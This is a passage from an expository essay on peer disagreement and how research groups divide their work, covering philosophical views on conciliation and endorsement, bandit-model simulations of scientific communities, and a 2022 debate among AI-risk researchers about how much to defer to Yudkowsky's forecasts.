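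Jack can choose which claims he accepts. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* describes Elgin's view that accepting a claim means being willing to use it as a premise in reasoning, or to act on it when the aim is to find things out. If Jack stopped accepting every claim that his peers dispute, he would have few premises left to reason from. If all palaeontologists did the same, they would be left with what Elgin calls a "sparse and moth-eaten fabric" of commitments. She therefore allows, but doesn't require, both sides to go on accepting their views, as long as they are competent and the evidence is equivocal.

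Elgin's argument about choice doesn't count against conciliation as a standard for good beliefs. She grants that people can assess things nobody controls, such as rain on the day of a parade, and we can likewise say that Jack's credence is too high without supposing he chose it. Her account of acceptance is therefore compatible with conciliation. Jack's confidence can fall to whatever level Jill's opinion warrants, and he can still use his theory to decide where to dig.

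Fleisher himself proposes a more demanding attitude, which he calls endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory reasons from it and plans her research around it, as Jack might, but she is also ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it and sticks with it through setbacks. She does this to help the field as a whole. She may think the theory improbable, but she must not know that it is false. Fleisher uses this condition to rule out endorsing the denial of human-caused climate change.

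The reasons for endorsing a theory include anything about it that would make research go better, such as being easy to test or having few people working on it, but Fleisher argues that each field has standards for which benefits count. If working on theory A meant moving to a laboratory beside a good sandwich shop, and eating well helped a researcher think, that still wouldn't be the right kind of reason to endorse A. Similarly, a chess player might win by moving a rook so that his sleeve rides up and his opponent sees a frightening tattoo, but this isn't a chess reason for the move.

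Fleisher also wants endorsement to have inertia, so that a researcher who has endorsed a theory gives it up only for something much better. This protects expensive projects from misleading early results, but it could also have protected the phlogiston theory. Fleisher's main limit is that a researcher can't endorse what she knows to be false, and Priestley never thought he knew the phlogiston theory was false. A group that adopts endorsement would do well to agree in advance what results would make it stop endorsing a theory.

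### Setting disagreement aside

Ellie doesn't have to find the signalling theory convincing, whereas Barnett's version of the position starts from a person's inclination, meaning what she does find convincing, as in his example of the two doctors. *Six Roles for Inclination* compares this to working out a sum, getting 3, and finding 4 in the back of the book. After checking your work three times, you may conclude that the answer is probably 4, even though 3 still seems right.

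In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett imagines that Pat is a physicalist, someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical, at a time when most philosophers agree with her. Opinion then shifts towards dualism, the view that the mind is not entirely physical. Pat studies the new arguments and finds them weak. If she trusts her colleagues, she should now think dualism is more likely, and if she had to bet, she should bet on it. But Barnett thinks it would be strange for her to become a dualist because dualism had become popular, when physicalism still seems better to her whenever she reviews the arguments. She can remain a physicalist and defend the view sincerely.

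This gives a group a way to decide who should work on B. If four of the ten were inclined towards B before hearing the others' opinions, they are the obvious people to develop it. But if all ten were inclined towards A, there is nobody to develop B under Barnett's approach, and the group needs someone like Ellie.

Barnett thinks people should still heed some reasons to doubt themselves. A philosopher who learns that she tends to overrate elegant theories should normally correct for it, because doing so makes her more accurate and still leaves plenty of room for people to differ. By contrast, if everyone corrected for disagreement when choosing which view to defend, they would all end up undecided. Barnett weighs accuracy against variety and sincerity, and he accepts that in some cases either choice is reasonable. For example, a philosopher might keep an elegant theory because she defends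 it with unusual skill.

### Keeping two numbers

The two numbers that Lewis wanted Adam to keep correspond to what some people outside academic philosophy call an independent impression and an all-things-considered belief. Nelson and Hal Finney, who supplied the example of the two coins, were drawing this distinction in 2008, and by 2021 people in the effective altruism movement, who try to work out how to do the most good, were using these names for it. Like an inclination, an independent impression can reflect other people's reasons, but not the bare fact that they disagree. An all-things-considered belief reflects both.

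Much as Lewis advised Adam, people should keep track of both their own impression and their all-things-considered belief, be willing to report the impression even when experts disagree with it, and base decisions on the all-things-considered belief. They should also say which of the two they are reporting, which helps prevent information cascades.

The rule about decisions applies less clearly to research. In one of Barnett's examples, Holly is one of fifty doctors who both treat and research an illness. Forty-five of them think drug X works better, and five, including Holly, think drug Y does. When these doctors have disagreed before, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should therefore give her patients X. But it may make sense for her to study Y, especially if doctors do their best research on the drug that seems better to them.

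Holly can use the same all-things-considered credence of 0.1 in Y both to treat patients and to choose her research. The two choices can differ because her patients need the drug that is more likely to work, while the research community needs someone to find out whether the forty-five are wrong. Her independent impression matters mostly because it affects how well she will do the research.

A person's role can also determine which of their views others need to hear. Another of Barnett's characters, Gavin, is an expert who favours a policy that most other experts think would do harm, and he has usually been wrong when outnumbered like this. If he is the governor and can enact the policy alone, he should veto it. If he sits on a committee of experts, he should argue for it, because the others can then look for the flaw in his reasoning or learn that he noticed something they missed. Barnett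 is less sure how Gavin should vote in a public referendum, and doesn't think any general rule settles it.

### Working on a theory one doubts

The main objection is that people may work badly on theories they don't believe. Someone who gives a theory a credence of 0.3 may stop at the first bad result or not look for the clever experiment that would save it. Barnett suspects that many philosophers work most energetically and creatively when they sincerely identify with a view, though he doesn't test this.

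Some psychological research supports the same conclusion. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* describes work by Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks, can help a group. If each member searches hard for arguments for one solution and the others then test those arguments, the group gets through the possible solutions faster than if every member weighed them all. Hallsson and Kappel surveyed recent studies and found that people who want a conclusion to be true are better at finding good reasons for it and at criticising reasons against it. A researcher who doubts her own theory may lose some of this advantage.

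The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues (2001) tested whether a group can get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to disagree. Groups with real dissent did better than groups with only an assigned devil's advocate. Nemeth and her colleagues suggested that a devil's advocate may even make people more rigid, because they come away feeling that they have considered the alternatives. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found that real differences of opinion also did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that confirmed their existing view.

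*Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* takes these results to show that a group needs people who accept different views, not merely entertain them. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Real dissenters usually believe what they say, so the results could equally mean that a group needs dissenting beliefs. Ellie falls between a real dissenter and a devil's advocate. She doubts her theory, as a devil's advocate may, but she chose it herself and has staked years of work on it. The experiments also compared how groups did with each kind of dissenter, not how well a believer and a doubter would each carry out a long research project.

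They do give a group reason to look first for people already inclined towards unpopular theories, rather than assign those theories at random. Fleisher's account also supports this, since he counts a researcher's enthusiasm for a theory among the legitimate reasons to endorse it.

Even if doubt does make people less effective, dividing the work can still pay. Suppose that the four people on B each have only a 20% chance of proving it if it is true, while the six on A keep their 30%. The group then succeeds 79.5% of the time, still well above the 68.0% it gets with everyone on A. Doubt would have to cut the chance for each person on B from 30% to below 6% before the group did better with nobody there. (Researchers have also built simulations that vary belief and pursuit separately, which bear on whether a group needs dissenting beliefs at all.)

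### Publishing what one doesn't believe

Ellie also tells other scientists that the signalling theory is true, which may seem dishonest. Dang and Bright defend people like her in *Scientific Conclusions Need Not Be Accurate, Justified, or Believed by their Authors*. In their example, Zahra spends months testing a new hypothesis with the best methods in her field. She knows the existing research is against it on balance, and she doesn't fully believe it, but she argues for it in a paper. The reviewers are sceptical but think the paper is worth publishing. Later work shows that the hypothesis was false. Dang and Bright think Zahra behaved exactly as a scientist should.

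Dang and Bright's historical case is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays and gamma rays were mostly streams of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. Most physicists thought they were pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Charles Barkla's experiments supported the pulse theory, and he and Bragg argued about it in a long series of letters to *Nature*. In 1912 an experiment showed that crystals diffract X-rays, which would not happen if the rays were streams of material particles. Part of the disagreement arose because Bragg had used higher-energy X-rays, which behave more like particles, and Barkla had used lower-energy ones. Dang and Bright argue that physicists discovered how much this difference in energy mattered only because both men published.

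Bragg's case is better evidence that false conclusions can be useful than that scientists needn't believe what they publish. Dang and Bright rely on a 1910 letter in which Bragg called his theory the best model available and said he had "no right to claim more". But he could have written that about a theory he thought fairly likely. He also qualified some of his claims in print, so his public and private views may not have differed much.

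Dang and Bright also argue, more generally, that scientists who know how often new results in their field turn out to be wrong have good reason to doubt their own. If journals published only conclusions that their authors believed, they would exclude the scientists who had thought hardest about this and favour those who were ignorant of it or thought themselves exceptional. Dang and Bright propose instead that a scientist may publish a conclusion if she would be justified in believing it based on her own properly conducted study and the earlier work her field expects her to take into account.

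One could instead ask Zahra to write that her data favour the hypothesis and that others should test it. Dang and Bright accept that scientists could write this way, but they care more about which claims deserve further work than about how people word them. The wording matters, however, when a group's members conciliate. All ten researchers give A a credence of 0.7, but if six publish papers asserting A and four publish papers asserting B, a reader who takes the papers as statements of belief will think the field is almost evenly split. Stating each author's credence in the paper would prevent this mistake.

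Fleisher's *Endorsement and assertion* (2019) distinguishes two things researchers do when they assert something. Sometimes they add to the field's shared evidence, as when Ellie reports how her moths behaved. At other times they advocate a theory to start or continue a debate. *A Defense of Endorsement* explains that Ellie's colleagues should be able to take her word for the first kind of assertion, but she expects them to argue with the second. Fleisher concludes that such advocacy can be sincere because it isn't deceptive.

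This reply works only if the audience knows which kind of assertion it is hearing. Specialists reading a journal usually know, but students, journalists and ministers may not. Dang and Bright limit their argument to what scientists tell other scientists, and hold advice to policymakers to a different standard. Giesecke gave his fatality rate to the public, so he couldn't have used their argument to defend the figure if he hadn't believed it.

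Elizabeth Jackson objects that endorsement is spineless. Fleisher imagines giving a conference talk saying that a certain theory of justification is correct, then admitting over drinks that he is only about 40% confident in it. Jackson thinks philosophers should stand by their deepest convictions everywhere, including those about God or factory farming. Fleisher answers that some people may have good enough evidence to believe such things despite the disagreement, and that his view allows them to. For the rest, he thinks it takes courage and humility to defend a theory for years while admitting that it is probably wrong.

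Conciliationists can reply similarly to the objection that, by their own view, they should doubt conciliationism. Fleisher, in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, argues that they can endorse the view and go on defending it without claiming to believe it. This lets them continue the argument consistently, but it gives nobody else a reason to think that conciliationism is true.

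## Whether a group needs dissenting beliefs or only varied research

If researchers can test theories they doubt, as Ellie does, the main group-level argument for steadfastness fails. The dispute over *Homo floresiensis* led to new evidence, but researchers who agreed with each other could have collected it too.

A defender of steadfastness can answer that researchers mostly test the theories they believe. If that is true, a group that agrees on one theory will soon stop working on the others, and the only reliable way to keep its research varied is to keep its beliefs varied. Historical cases rarely separate belief from research, but a modeller can simulate researchers who follow one rule for forming beliefs and another for choosing what to test, and can change either rule alone.

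### Theories as slot machines

Most of these simulations are bandit models, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. Each theory is a machine that pays out at a fixed rate. The researchers don't know all the rates, and they can learn about a machine only by playing it. The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a version for groups in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied it to science.

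Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, describes medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and are unsure whether a new one is better or worse. In his simulations the old treatment succeeds half the time, and the researchers think that the new one succeeds at a rate of either 0.501 or 0.499. Each has a credence that it is the better treatment. A round goes like this:

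1. Each researcher chooses the treatment she thinks is better, so she tries the new one only if her credence is above 0.5.
2. She gives it to a batch of patients, say 1,000, and counts the successes.
3. She shares the result with the colleagues in her network.
4. Everyone updates on the results they have seen, using Bayes's theorem.

If the new treatment succeeds *k* times in *n*, the odds that it is better change by a factor of (0.501/0.499)^(2*k* − *n*). A batch with 484 successes in 1,000 multiplies the odds by 0.88, which lowers a researcher's credence from 0.52 to 0.49, so she goes back to the old treatment. Even if the new treatment is better, about 15% of batches turn out at least this badly.

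Going back to the old treatment is risky because treating patients with it produces no evidence about the new one. Once everybody has gone back, the group never finds out if that was a mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four researchers, whose credences that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but there is a 16% chance that both get a result that is 1.5 times as likely if it is worse. If that happens and all four see both results, their credences fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, and nobody tries the new treatment again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would still have been 0.56, and she would have tried the treatment again.

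Conciliation would have been even worse for these four. Their average credence is 0.4975, so if they had all adopted it before starting, nobody would have tried the new treatment. But that assumes each of them tests only the treatment they think is better. They could also have agreed on 0.4975 and asked two of the group to try the new treatment anyway, which would have given them the same evidence as the disagreement did.

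### When sharing less helps

Zollman's own remedy was to let fewer people see each result. He compared three kinds of group: a circle, where each researcher shares results with two neighbours; a wheel, which is a circle with one member in contact with all the others; and a fully connected group, where everyone shares with everyone. Across 10,000 runs for each group size, the circle found the better treatment most often and the fully connected group least often.

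He then tried every possible network of three to six people. Four of the five most accurate networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest were fully connected or close to it. When only one person was still trying the new treatment, a highly connected group was almost three times as likely as a sparse one to have nobody trying it in the next round. Sparse networks keep unlucky results from spreading, but they also slow the spread of good results, so greater accuracy takes more time.

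Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in a similar way. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria living in the stomach in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and few took it up again until the late 1970s. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the responsible bacterium well. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later established that it is the main cause of ulcers, and they won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, had treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, apparently with great success, but he couldn't get his results published, and the authorities eventually fined him. His persistence may have helped his patients, but it did little for the field because other researchers didn't have his data.

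*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a much wider range of settings and found that sharing less improves accuracy only when the problem is hard, meaning that the group is small, the batches are small, or the two treatments are almost equally good. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the circle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and it had disappeared by 0.525. This makes sense because batches mislead less often as the gap between the treatments grows. A batch of 1,000 points the wrong way about 46% of the time at a rate of 0.501, but only about 5% of the time at 0.525.

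The circle is still slower than the fully connected group. With a hundred researchers and a success rate of 0.501, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The circle always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

Many research groups are small and work on hard problems, so the effect could matter to them. But Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to restrict the flow of data just when good data are scarce. They prefer other remedies, such as requiring more evidence before anyone drops a theory, or having researchers stubborn or exploratory enough to keep investigating both theories.

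Stubbornness can replace isolation as a way to sustain disagreement in these models. In a later version, Zollman gave researchers strong initial opinions that took a lot of evidence to shift, and the fully connected groups then did best. Groups needed disagreement to last for a while and then end, but those that were both stubborn and poorly connected often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

Exploration also changes how much groups should share. Rosenstock and colleagues reran a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman in which researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When eight researchers did this 5% of the time, they performed better if each shared results with only two neighbours, but when they did it 35% of the time, sharing with the whole group worked better. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognise.

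### Odd methods and odd beliefs

A researcher who sees only two colleagues' results is worse informed than one who sees them all, but her group may do better on hard problems. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks study this kind of gap between individuals and groups in *The Independence Thesis*. The thesis is that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that rational groups can consist of irrational individuals. They make the thesis precise in several ways and prove that some versions are true and others false, depending on how one judges the individuals and the group.

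The second half of the thesis supports some odd research methods but gives little support to odd beliefs, though people sometimes use it to defend stubborn believers. In this model, a researcher's method is only a rule for choosing what to do next, given the results she has seen, and Mayo-Wilson and colleagues say that an action is something observable, not a psychological state. Working alone, someone who tests the same theory whatever happens would never switch if she had picked the worse one. But if a community has one such person on each theory, everyone else gets a steady supply of data about both and can follow the better one. These people don't have to believe in their theories for this to work.

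Her method may not even be irrational. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about claims that a real group does well because its members are irrational. They reinterpret one prominent example, the information cascade, as cooperation in finding things out. The researcher who never changes theory might be cooperating too. If she knows that others rely on her data, her choice is no stranger than Ash's vote for an answer she thinks is probably wrong.

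### Douven's trade-off

Igor Douven's *Simulating peer disagreements* (2010) is the best-known attempt to test conciliation itself in a simulation. He used a model in which each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 about some quantity, and receives a noisy signal of its true value every round. The person's next opinion is:

*w* × (average opinion of the people she listens to) + (1 − *w*) × (the latest signal)

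Douven's steadfast researchers ignored one another's opinions, with *w* at 0.5. His conciliators averaged their opinions with those of everyone within 0.1 of their own, with *w* at 0.9. The steadfast groups got fairly close to the truth quickly but then stopped improving. The conciliators took longer but ended up closer. Douven concluded that the right response to disagreement depends on whether a group cares more about speed or accuracy.

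In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues reproduced these results and found that the trade-off comes from the two values of *w*. One can check this with a little arithmetic. Each round multiplies what remains of a person's initial error by *w*. If she listens only to herself, the variance of her error settles at (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*) times the variance of the signal. The table compares her with a group of ten people who all start with the same error and average everyone's opinions. The last column gives the typical long-run error as a share of the typical error in one signal.

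| *w* | Listens to | Initial error left after 5 rounds | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Herself | 3% | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | All ten | 3% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | Herself | 59% | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | All ten | 59% | 0.12 |

Raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.9 accounts for all the lost speed and most of the gain in accuracy, even for someone who ignores her peers. When Justin and colleagues gave both groups the same *w*, the conciliators were at least as accurate as the steadfast researchers, and speed depended mainly on *w*.

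Douven's model has another limitation that matters more here. Everyone gets the same kind of signal every round, whatever they believe, and nobody chooses what to investigate, so the model can't show whether agreement narrows a group's research. It also combines believing and inquiring in one step, in which people take in the signal and their peers' opinions together. And if opinions are estimates, averaging them changes what people believe and not just their confidence, as in the restaurant bill case.

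### Setting belief and inquiry separately

Justin and colleagues built a bandit model to separate these steps. Its two machines pay out at rates of 0.501 and 0.500. Unlike the doctors in Zollman's example, the researchers don't know either rate at the start. Each researcher begins with an imaginary record for each machine, with random numbers of successes and failures, each between 1 and 250. Her estimate of a machine's rate is the share of successes in its record, and she updates it by adding new results to the record.

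Each round, researchers choose a machine, play it 1,000 times, share their data with the whole group and update. They then share their estimates and respond to any disagreement. The model has three rules for responding:

- Steadfast researchers ignore the others' estimates.
- Under belief conciliation, everyone adopts the group's average estimate for each machine.
- Under resilience conciliation, researchers keep their estimates but treat them as resting on less evidence, especially if the disagreement is large. This makes them easier to move. Someone who has seen 10,000 successes in 20,000 plays and then sees 60 in 100 goes from 0.5 to only 0.5005. Someone who had seen 10 in 20 goes to 0.583.

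It also has three rules for choosing a machine, which the paper calls zetetic norms, meaning norms of inquiry:

- Always play the current favourite.
- Play the favourite, but with a 0.5% chance each round of playing the other machine instead.
- Keep playing the same machine until the other has looked better for 10 rounds.

Justin and colleagues tried all nine combinations in groups of 3 to 12, with 1,000 runs of 10,000 rounds for each setting. A run counted as a success if everyone ended up choosing the better machine.

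| How members choose what to test | How conciliators did |
|---|---|
| Always the favourite | Significantly worse than steadfast researchers |
| Favourite, with 0.5% random exploration | As well as steadfast researchers |
| Switch after 10 rounds | Worse than steadfast researchers, but better than conciliators who always played the favourite |
| Switch after 50 rounds (ten members, belief conciliation or steadfastness) | 93.1% success, against 95.7% for steadfast researchers |

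Even if a researcher plays each machine 1,000 times, the worse one comes out ahead 47% of the time and the better one 51%, with ties making up the rest. A group can therefore easily favour the worse machine early on. Members who have averaged their estimates all rank the machines the same way, so if they always play the favourite, they all leave the better machine at once and get no more data that could correct the mistake. Resilience conciliation has a similar effect, because researchers who treat their estimates as poorly supported all move quickly towards whatever the latest data favour.

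Steadfast researchers who see the same data still differ because they started from different imaginary records. Suppose two of them begin with estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 for a machine, each based on 250 imaginary plays, and both then see it pay out 2,500 times in 5,000 plays. Their estimates become 0.490 and 0.510. That gap is small but about 19 times the true difference between the machines, so it can easily lead them to play different ones, and while they do, the group keeps collecting data on both.

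Even without disagreement, random exploration keeps an early mistake from cutting off the evidence. In a group of ten, somebody plays the less favoured machine in about one round in twenty. Over 10,000 rounds, that comes to about 500 batches, or half a million plays. At most group sizes, the exploring groups still failed in some runs, so the problem was hard enough that a harmful effect of conciliation could have shown up.

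Persistence closes the gap less completely. With a wait of 50 rounds, the difference of 2.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 2 points, so it is small but probably real. A likely reason is that conciliators all rank the machines the same way, so they start counting the 50 rounds against a machine at the same time. Those still playing it therefore tend to leave together, while steadfast researchers leave at different times. Justin and colleagues report that a longer wait shrinks the gap further.

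These results count against the claim that a group needs dissenting beliefs in themselves. In the simulation, disagreement helps by keeping the group trying both machines, and it adds little or nothing when something else keeps the group doing so. The comparison may even be slightly unfair to conciliators, because it scores groups only on where they end up. Conciliation also makes the typical member's estimates more accurate along the way, as a mathematical result of averaging, and this would matter to a group that has to act before round 10,000.

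They are also a warning to groups that conciliate and change nothing else. If members always work on whatever they currently think is best, steadfastness protects them from a mistake that conciliation makes more likely. A group that pools its beliefs needs another way to keep testing the less popular theory.

### Experiments with people

Experiments on human groups have mostly varied who can see whose work, and the results conflict. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of sixteen searched a hidden landscape for the spots worth the most points. Players could see their neighbours' choices and scores. Groups did better when their networks spread information quickly, even though the landscape had features expected to favour slower networks. Rosenstock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Mason, Jones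 and Goldstone (2008), in which less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was more difficult.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd also found that less connected groups did better. Their players combined ingredients to make remedies. Players in fully connected groups tended to copy their most successful members, and their solutions soon had little variety. Partly connected groups kept more varied solutions and developed complex remedies that the fully connected groups never produced.

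Whether copying helps a group depends on the task. In Mason and Watts's game, a good spot is valuable by itself, so once one player finds it, the others gain by copying her. In Derex and Boyd's task, the best remedies combined products from separate lines of work, so a group whose members all pursued the first success never developed the other ingredients it needed. Zollman's doctors face a somewhat different problem, because they have only two options and may abandon the better one after unlucky results. Huang argues in *Landscapes and Bandits* that one framework can cover both landscape searches and bandit problems, but a group still needs to know which kind of difficulty it faces. Two teams developing parts of a single method have more reason to work apart than two teams comparing finished methods.

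Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many methods improve a group's solutions by keeping them varied for a time. Their examples include people who are slow to change, errors in communication and sparse networks. This fits Derex and Boyd's result and the simulations. Mason and Watts's result suggests that the variety isn't always worth the delay.

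None of these experiments tests conciliation directly. The players shared solutions and scores, not credences, and nobody asked them to believe one thing and try another. They also didn't follow fixed rules. Mason and Watts found that the network influenced whether people explored or copied, whereas a simulated researcher explores 0.5% of the time in any network.

### What the simulated researchers don't do

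In bandit models, a simulated researcher works equally well on either machine, whatever she thinks of it. Experiments on devil's advocates give some reason to suspect that real people search less hard for evidence in favour of theories they doubt. If so, dissenting beliefs may help in a way that the models leave out.

The models also give groups a lot of time. A group of ten that explored 0.5% of the time and had only 20 rounds would expect to try the less favoured machine about once. It would learn almost nothing from one batch about machines this similar. A real group would have to devote much more of its effort to unpopular theories, and that can be expensive. Justin and colleagues note that an experiment in physics may need enormous investment in equipment, while psychologists can often run several lines of research cheaply. Doctors may also have ethical reasons not to keep giving patients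 a drug they think is much worse.

The machines also never change, whereas researchers often respond to a bad result by repairing the theory or finding a fault in the experiment. Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) tried to capture this in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*. In their simulation, each theory is a branching set of arguments, and a researcher who discovers an attack on one of her arguments looks for a defence. Researchers move to a rival theory only if their own has clearly fewer defended arguments. In this model, sharing more information with other teams tended to help, or at least did no harm. Borg and colleagues count a run as successful if no theory has more people working on it than the best one, which is easier to achieve than getting everyone to agree. Still, the result suggests that groups have less to fear from open communication if their members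 try to answer objections before abandoning a theory.

The steadfast researchers in the model by Justin and colleagues are unusually fair-minded, because they ignore their colleagues' opinions but count their data in full. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, model people who trust data less if it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. They use the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics as an example. Both camps want to help patients and can read the same studies. But one side thinks the other's doctors are quacks, and the other thinks its opponents serve the insurance industry, so each gives little weight to the other's findings. In the simulations, groups that discount evidence this way can split permanently into two camps, and their beliefs are typically less accurate. A dissenter in such a group may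 still produce useful data, but she and her colleagues will learn little from each other's results.

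## Whether a good forecasting record shows whose ideas to follow

A group that keeps some of its members on unpopular theories still has to choose which theories, and it can rarely judge them all in detail. It could instead look at how often each theory's author has been right before. In 2022, three people who work on AI risk debated how far to rely on such records, specifically Yudkowsky's.

### A pioneer with a mixed record

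Ben Garfinkel wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky published an essay that, as Garfinkel read it, treated everyone's death from AI as virtually certain. Garfinkel thought the essay contained few real arguments and had impressed people because of who wrote it. He granted that Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else and had developed many of the original arguments, but he listed several dramatic predictions that looked overconfident in hindsight. One was Yudkowsky's expectation, in his late teens and early twenties, that an emerging technology would kill everyone within a decade. Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who seems smart and has spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk.

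Richard Ngo, who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend), thought this was plainly false. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he argued that most people with fewer mistakes on their records had never made a big claim that could turn out wrong, and that for someone breaking new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine them all.

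Garfinkel replied that being an unusually innovative thinker is different from having credences that deserve unusual weight. The first person to take seriously the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it did. Garfinkel would still give pioneers some extra weight, other things being equal, but he sees reasons to give them less. They may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were too confident. Suppose the early evidence for an idea justifies a credence of 0.2, and people's estimates scatter around that. Those who estimate 0.6 are the most likely to set aside other work and develop the idea, so its pioneers will tend to have overestimated its probability, as in the winner's curse.

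Ngo also worried that scoring people's public statements would reward the wrong people, because some report their independent impressions and others their all-things-considered beliefs. Oliver averaged Adam's and Beatrice's credences without ever seeing the oak, and his squared error was lower than the average of theirs. Over many such trees, he would build a better record than two equally able people who did all the looking. If the group then gave Oliver more weight and Adam and Beatrice less, it would soon have no independent impressions worth averaging.

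Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought Ngo's position made sense for people whose job is to come up with new ideas. But funders have to decide now whether to move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI, and for them it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

### How much the numbers matter

Ngo doubted that exact credences would matter much, even to funders. If Yudkowsky's credences were twice as high as they should be, his forecasting score would suffer badly, but an error of that size rarely changes a grant decision in a field where every estimate is so uncertain.

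Shah thought the factor was often far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 99.99%. If so, work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000. Shah put the chance below 50%, so to him the same work matters in more than half.

Ngo replied with a calculation about one of Shah's own examples, an organisation that would help Yudkowsky get more work done. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Say that Yudkowsky gives them 0.9, while Ngo and everyone else in the field give them 0.1. A funder who gives Yudkowsky no special weight will end up at about 0.1. Another funder halves his 0.9 to correct for overconfidence, then gives the result 30% of the total weight:

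0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The second funder values the organisation about twice as highly as the first, which Ngo considered a small difference.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. If one person is 70% confident that a deworming charity's supporters are right and another is 50% confident, their estimates of the charity's value can still differ by more than a factor of 1.4.

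Each of them is right about some cases. If a funder gives one view a weight of *w*, and that view values a project at *r* times the rival view's figure, the weighted average is 1 + *w*(*r* − 1) times the rival's figure. In Ngo's example *r* is 4.5 and *w* is 0.3, which gives 2.05. In the pandemic example *r* is at most 1/5,000, and the same weight gives 0.70, so the average is only 30% below the rival's figure even though the other view considers the work nearly worthless. But if *r* were 1,000, the average would be about 301 times the rival's figure. Averaging therefore limits the influence of a view that considers a project nearly worthless, but lets a view that considers it enormously valuable dominate the decision.

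### Deferring to policies

Ngo had a way around this, which he worked out during the argument and then set out in Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022). It is for people who face several broad outlooks, or worldviews, and have no time or means to merge them into one. He advises them to combine what the worldviews recommend instead of what they claim:

1. Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, based on its record.
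2. Work out which decisions matter most according to each worldview.
3. Combine the recommendations into one plan, giving each worldview the most influence over the decisions that matter most to its supporters.

A funder could do this by dividing its budget among worldviews in proportion to their weight. A worldview with a tenth of the weight would get a tenth of the money, however extravagant its claims.

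Shah accepted that this was a reasonable way to defer, and that most of his earlier calculations didn't apply to it. But someone still has to set the weights, and moving one from 0.5 to 0.3 reallocates a fifth of all the resources. Ngo thought such changes would matter less than they seem to, because the cuts would fall on each worldview's lowest-priority spending. Diminishing returns do soften the effect. If a worldview's results grow with the square root of its funding, cutting its share from 0.5 to 0.3 takes away 40% of its money but only about 23% of its results, which is still a big loss.

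Ngo wanted the weights to reflect how well a person's past advice would have worked, and not how accurate their beliefs were. He imagined a version of the futurist Ray Kurzweil who correctly predicts that computing power will drive progress in AI, but who thinks individuals are powerless to affect the future. His forecasts would be excellent, and nobody would learn from him what to do. Shah agreed that past advice was the better guide in principle, but thought it was very hard to assess, partly because people mostly hear about advisers whose advice happened to work. The two of them gave rough marks out of ten to several ways of judging a thinker:

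| What to judge | Ease of judging (Shah) | Link to future impact (Shah) | Link to future impact (Ngo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated beliefs | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibration, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| How past advice would have worked | 1 | 7 | – |

These marks are guesses, and they show that the two disagreed less about calibration than it seemed from their argument. Shah said that nobody should literally calculate a Brier score to decide whom to defer to. They disagreed most about coherence. Ngo thought that people who achieve a great deal often have strong, coherent views, and Shah pointed out that many popular science books are coherent but wrong.

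Ngo's claim that good advice often doesn't depend on exact credences is plausible for research. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of arriving within a decade and someone who gives it 50% will probably both recommend working on it. The claim is less plausible for a choice like the risky treatment considered earlier, which was worthwhile only above a credence of 83%, so people with credences of 90% and 50% would give opposite advice about it.

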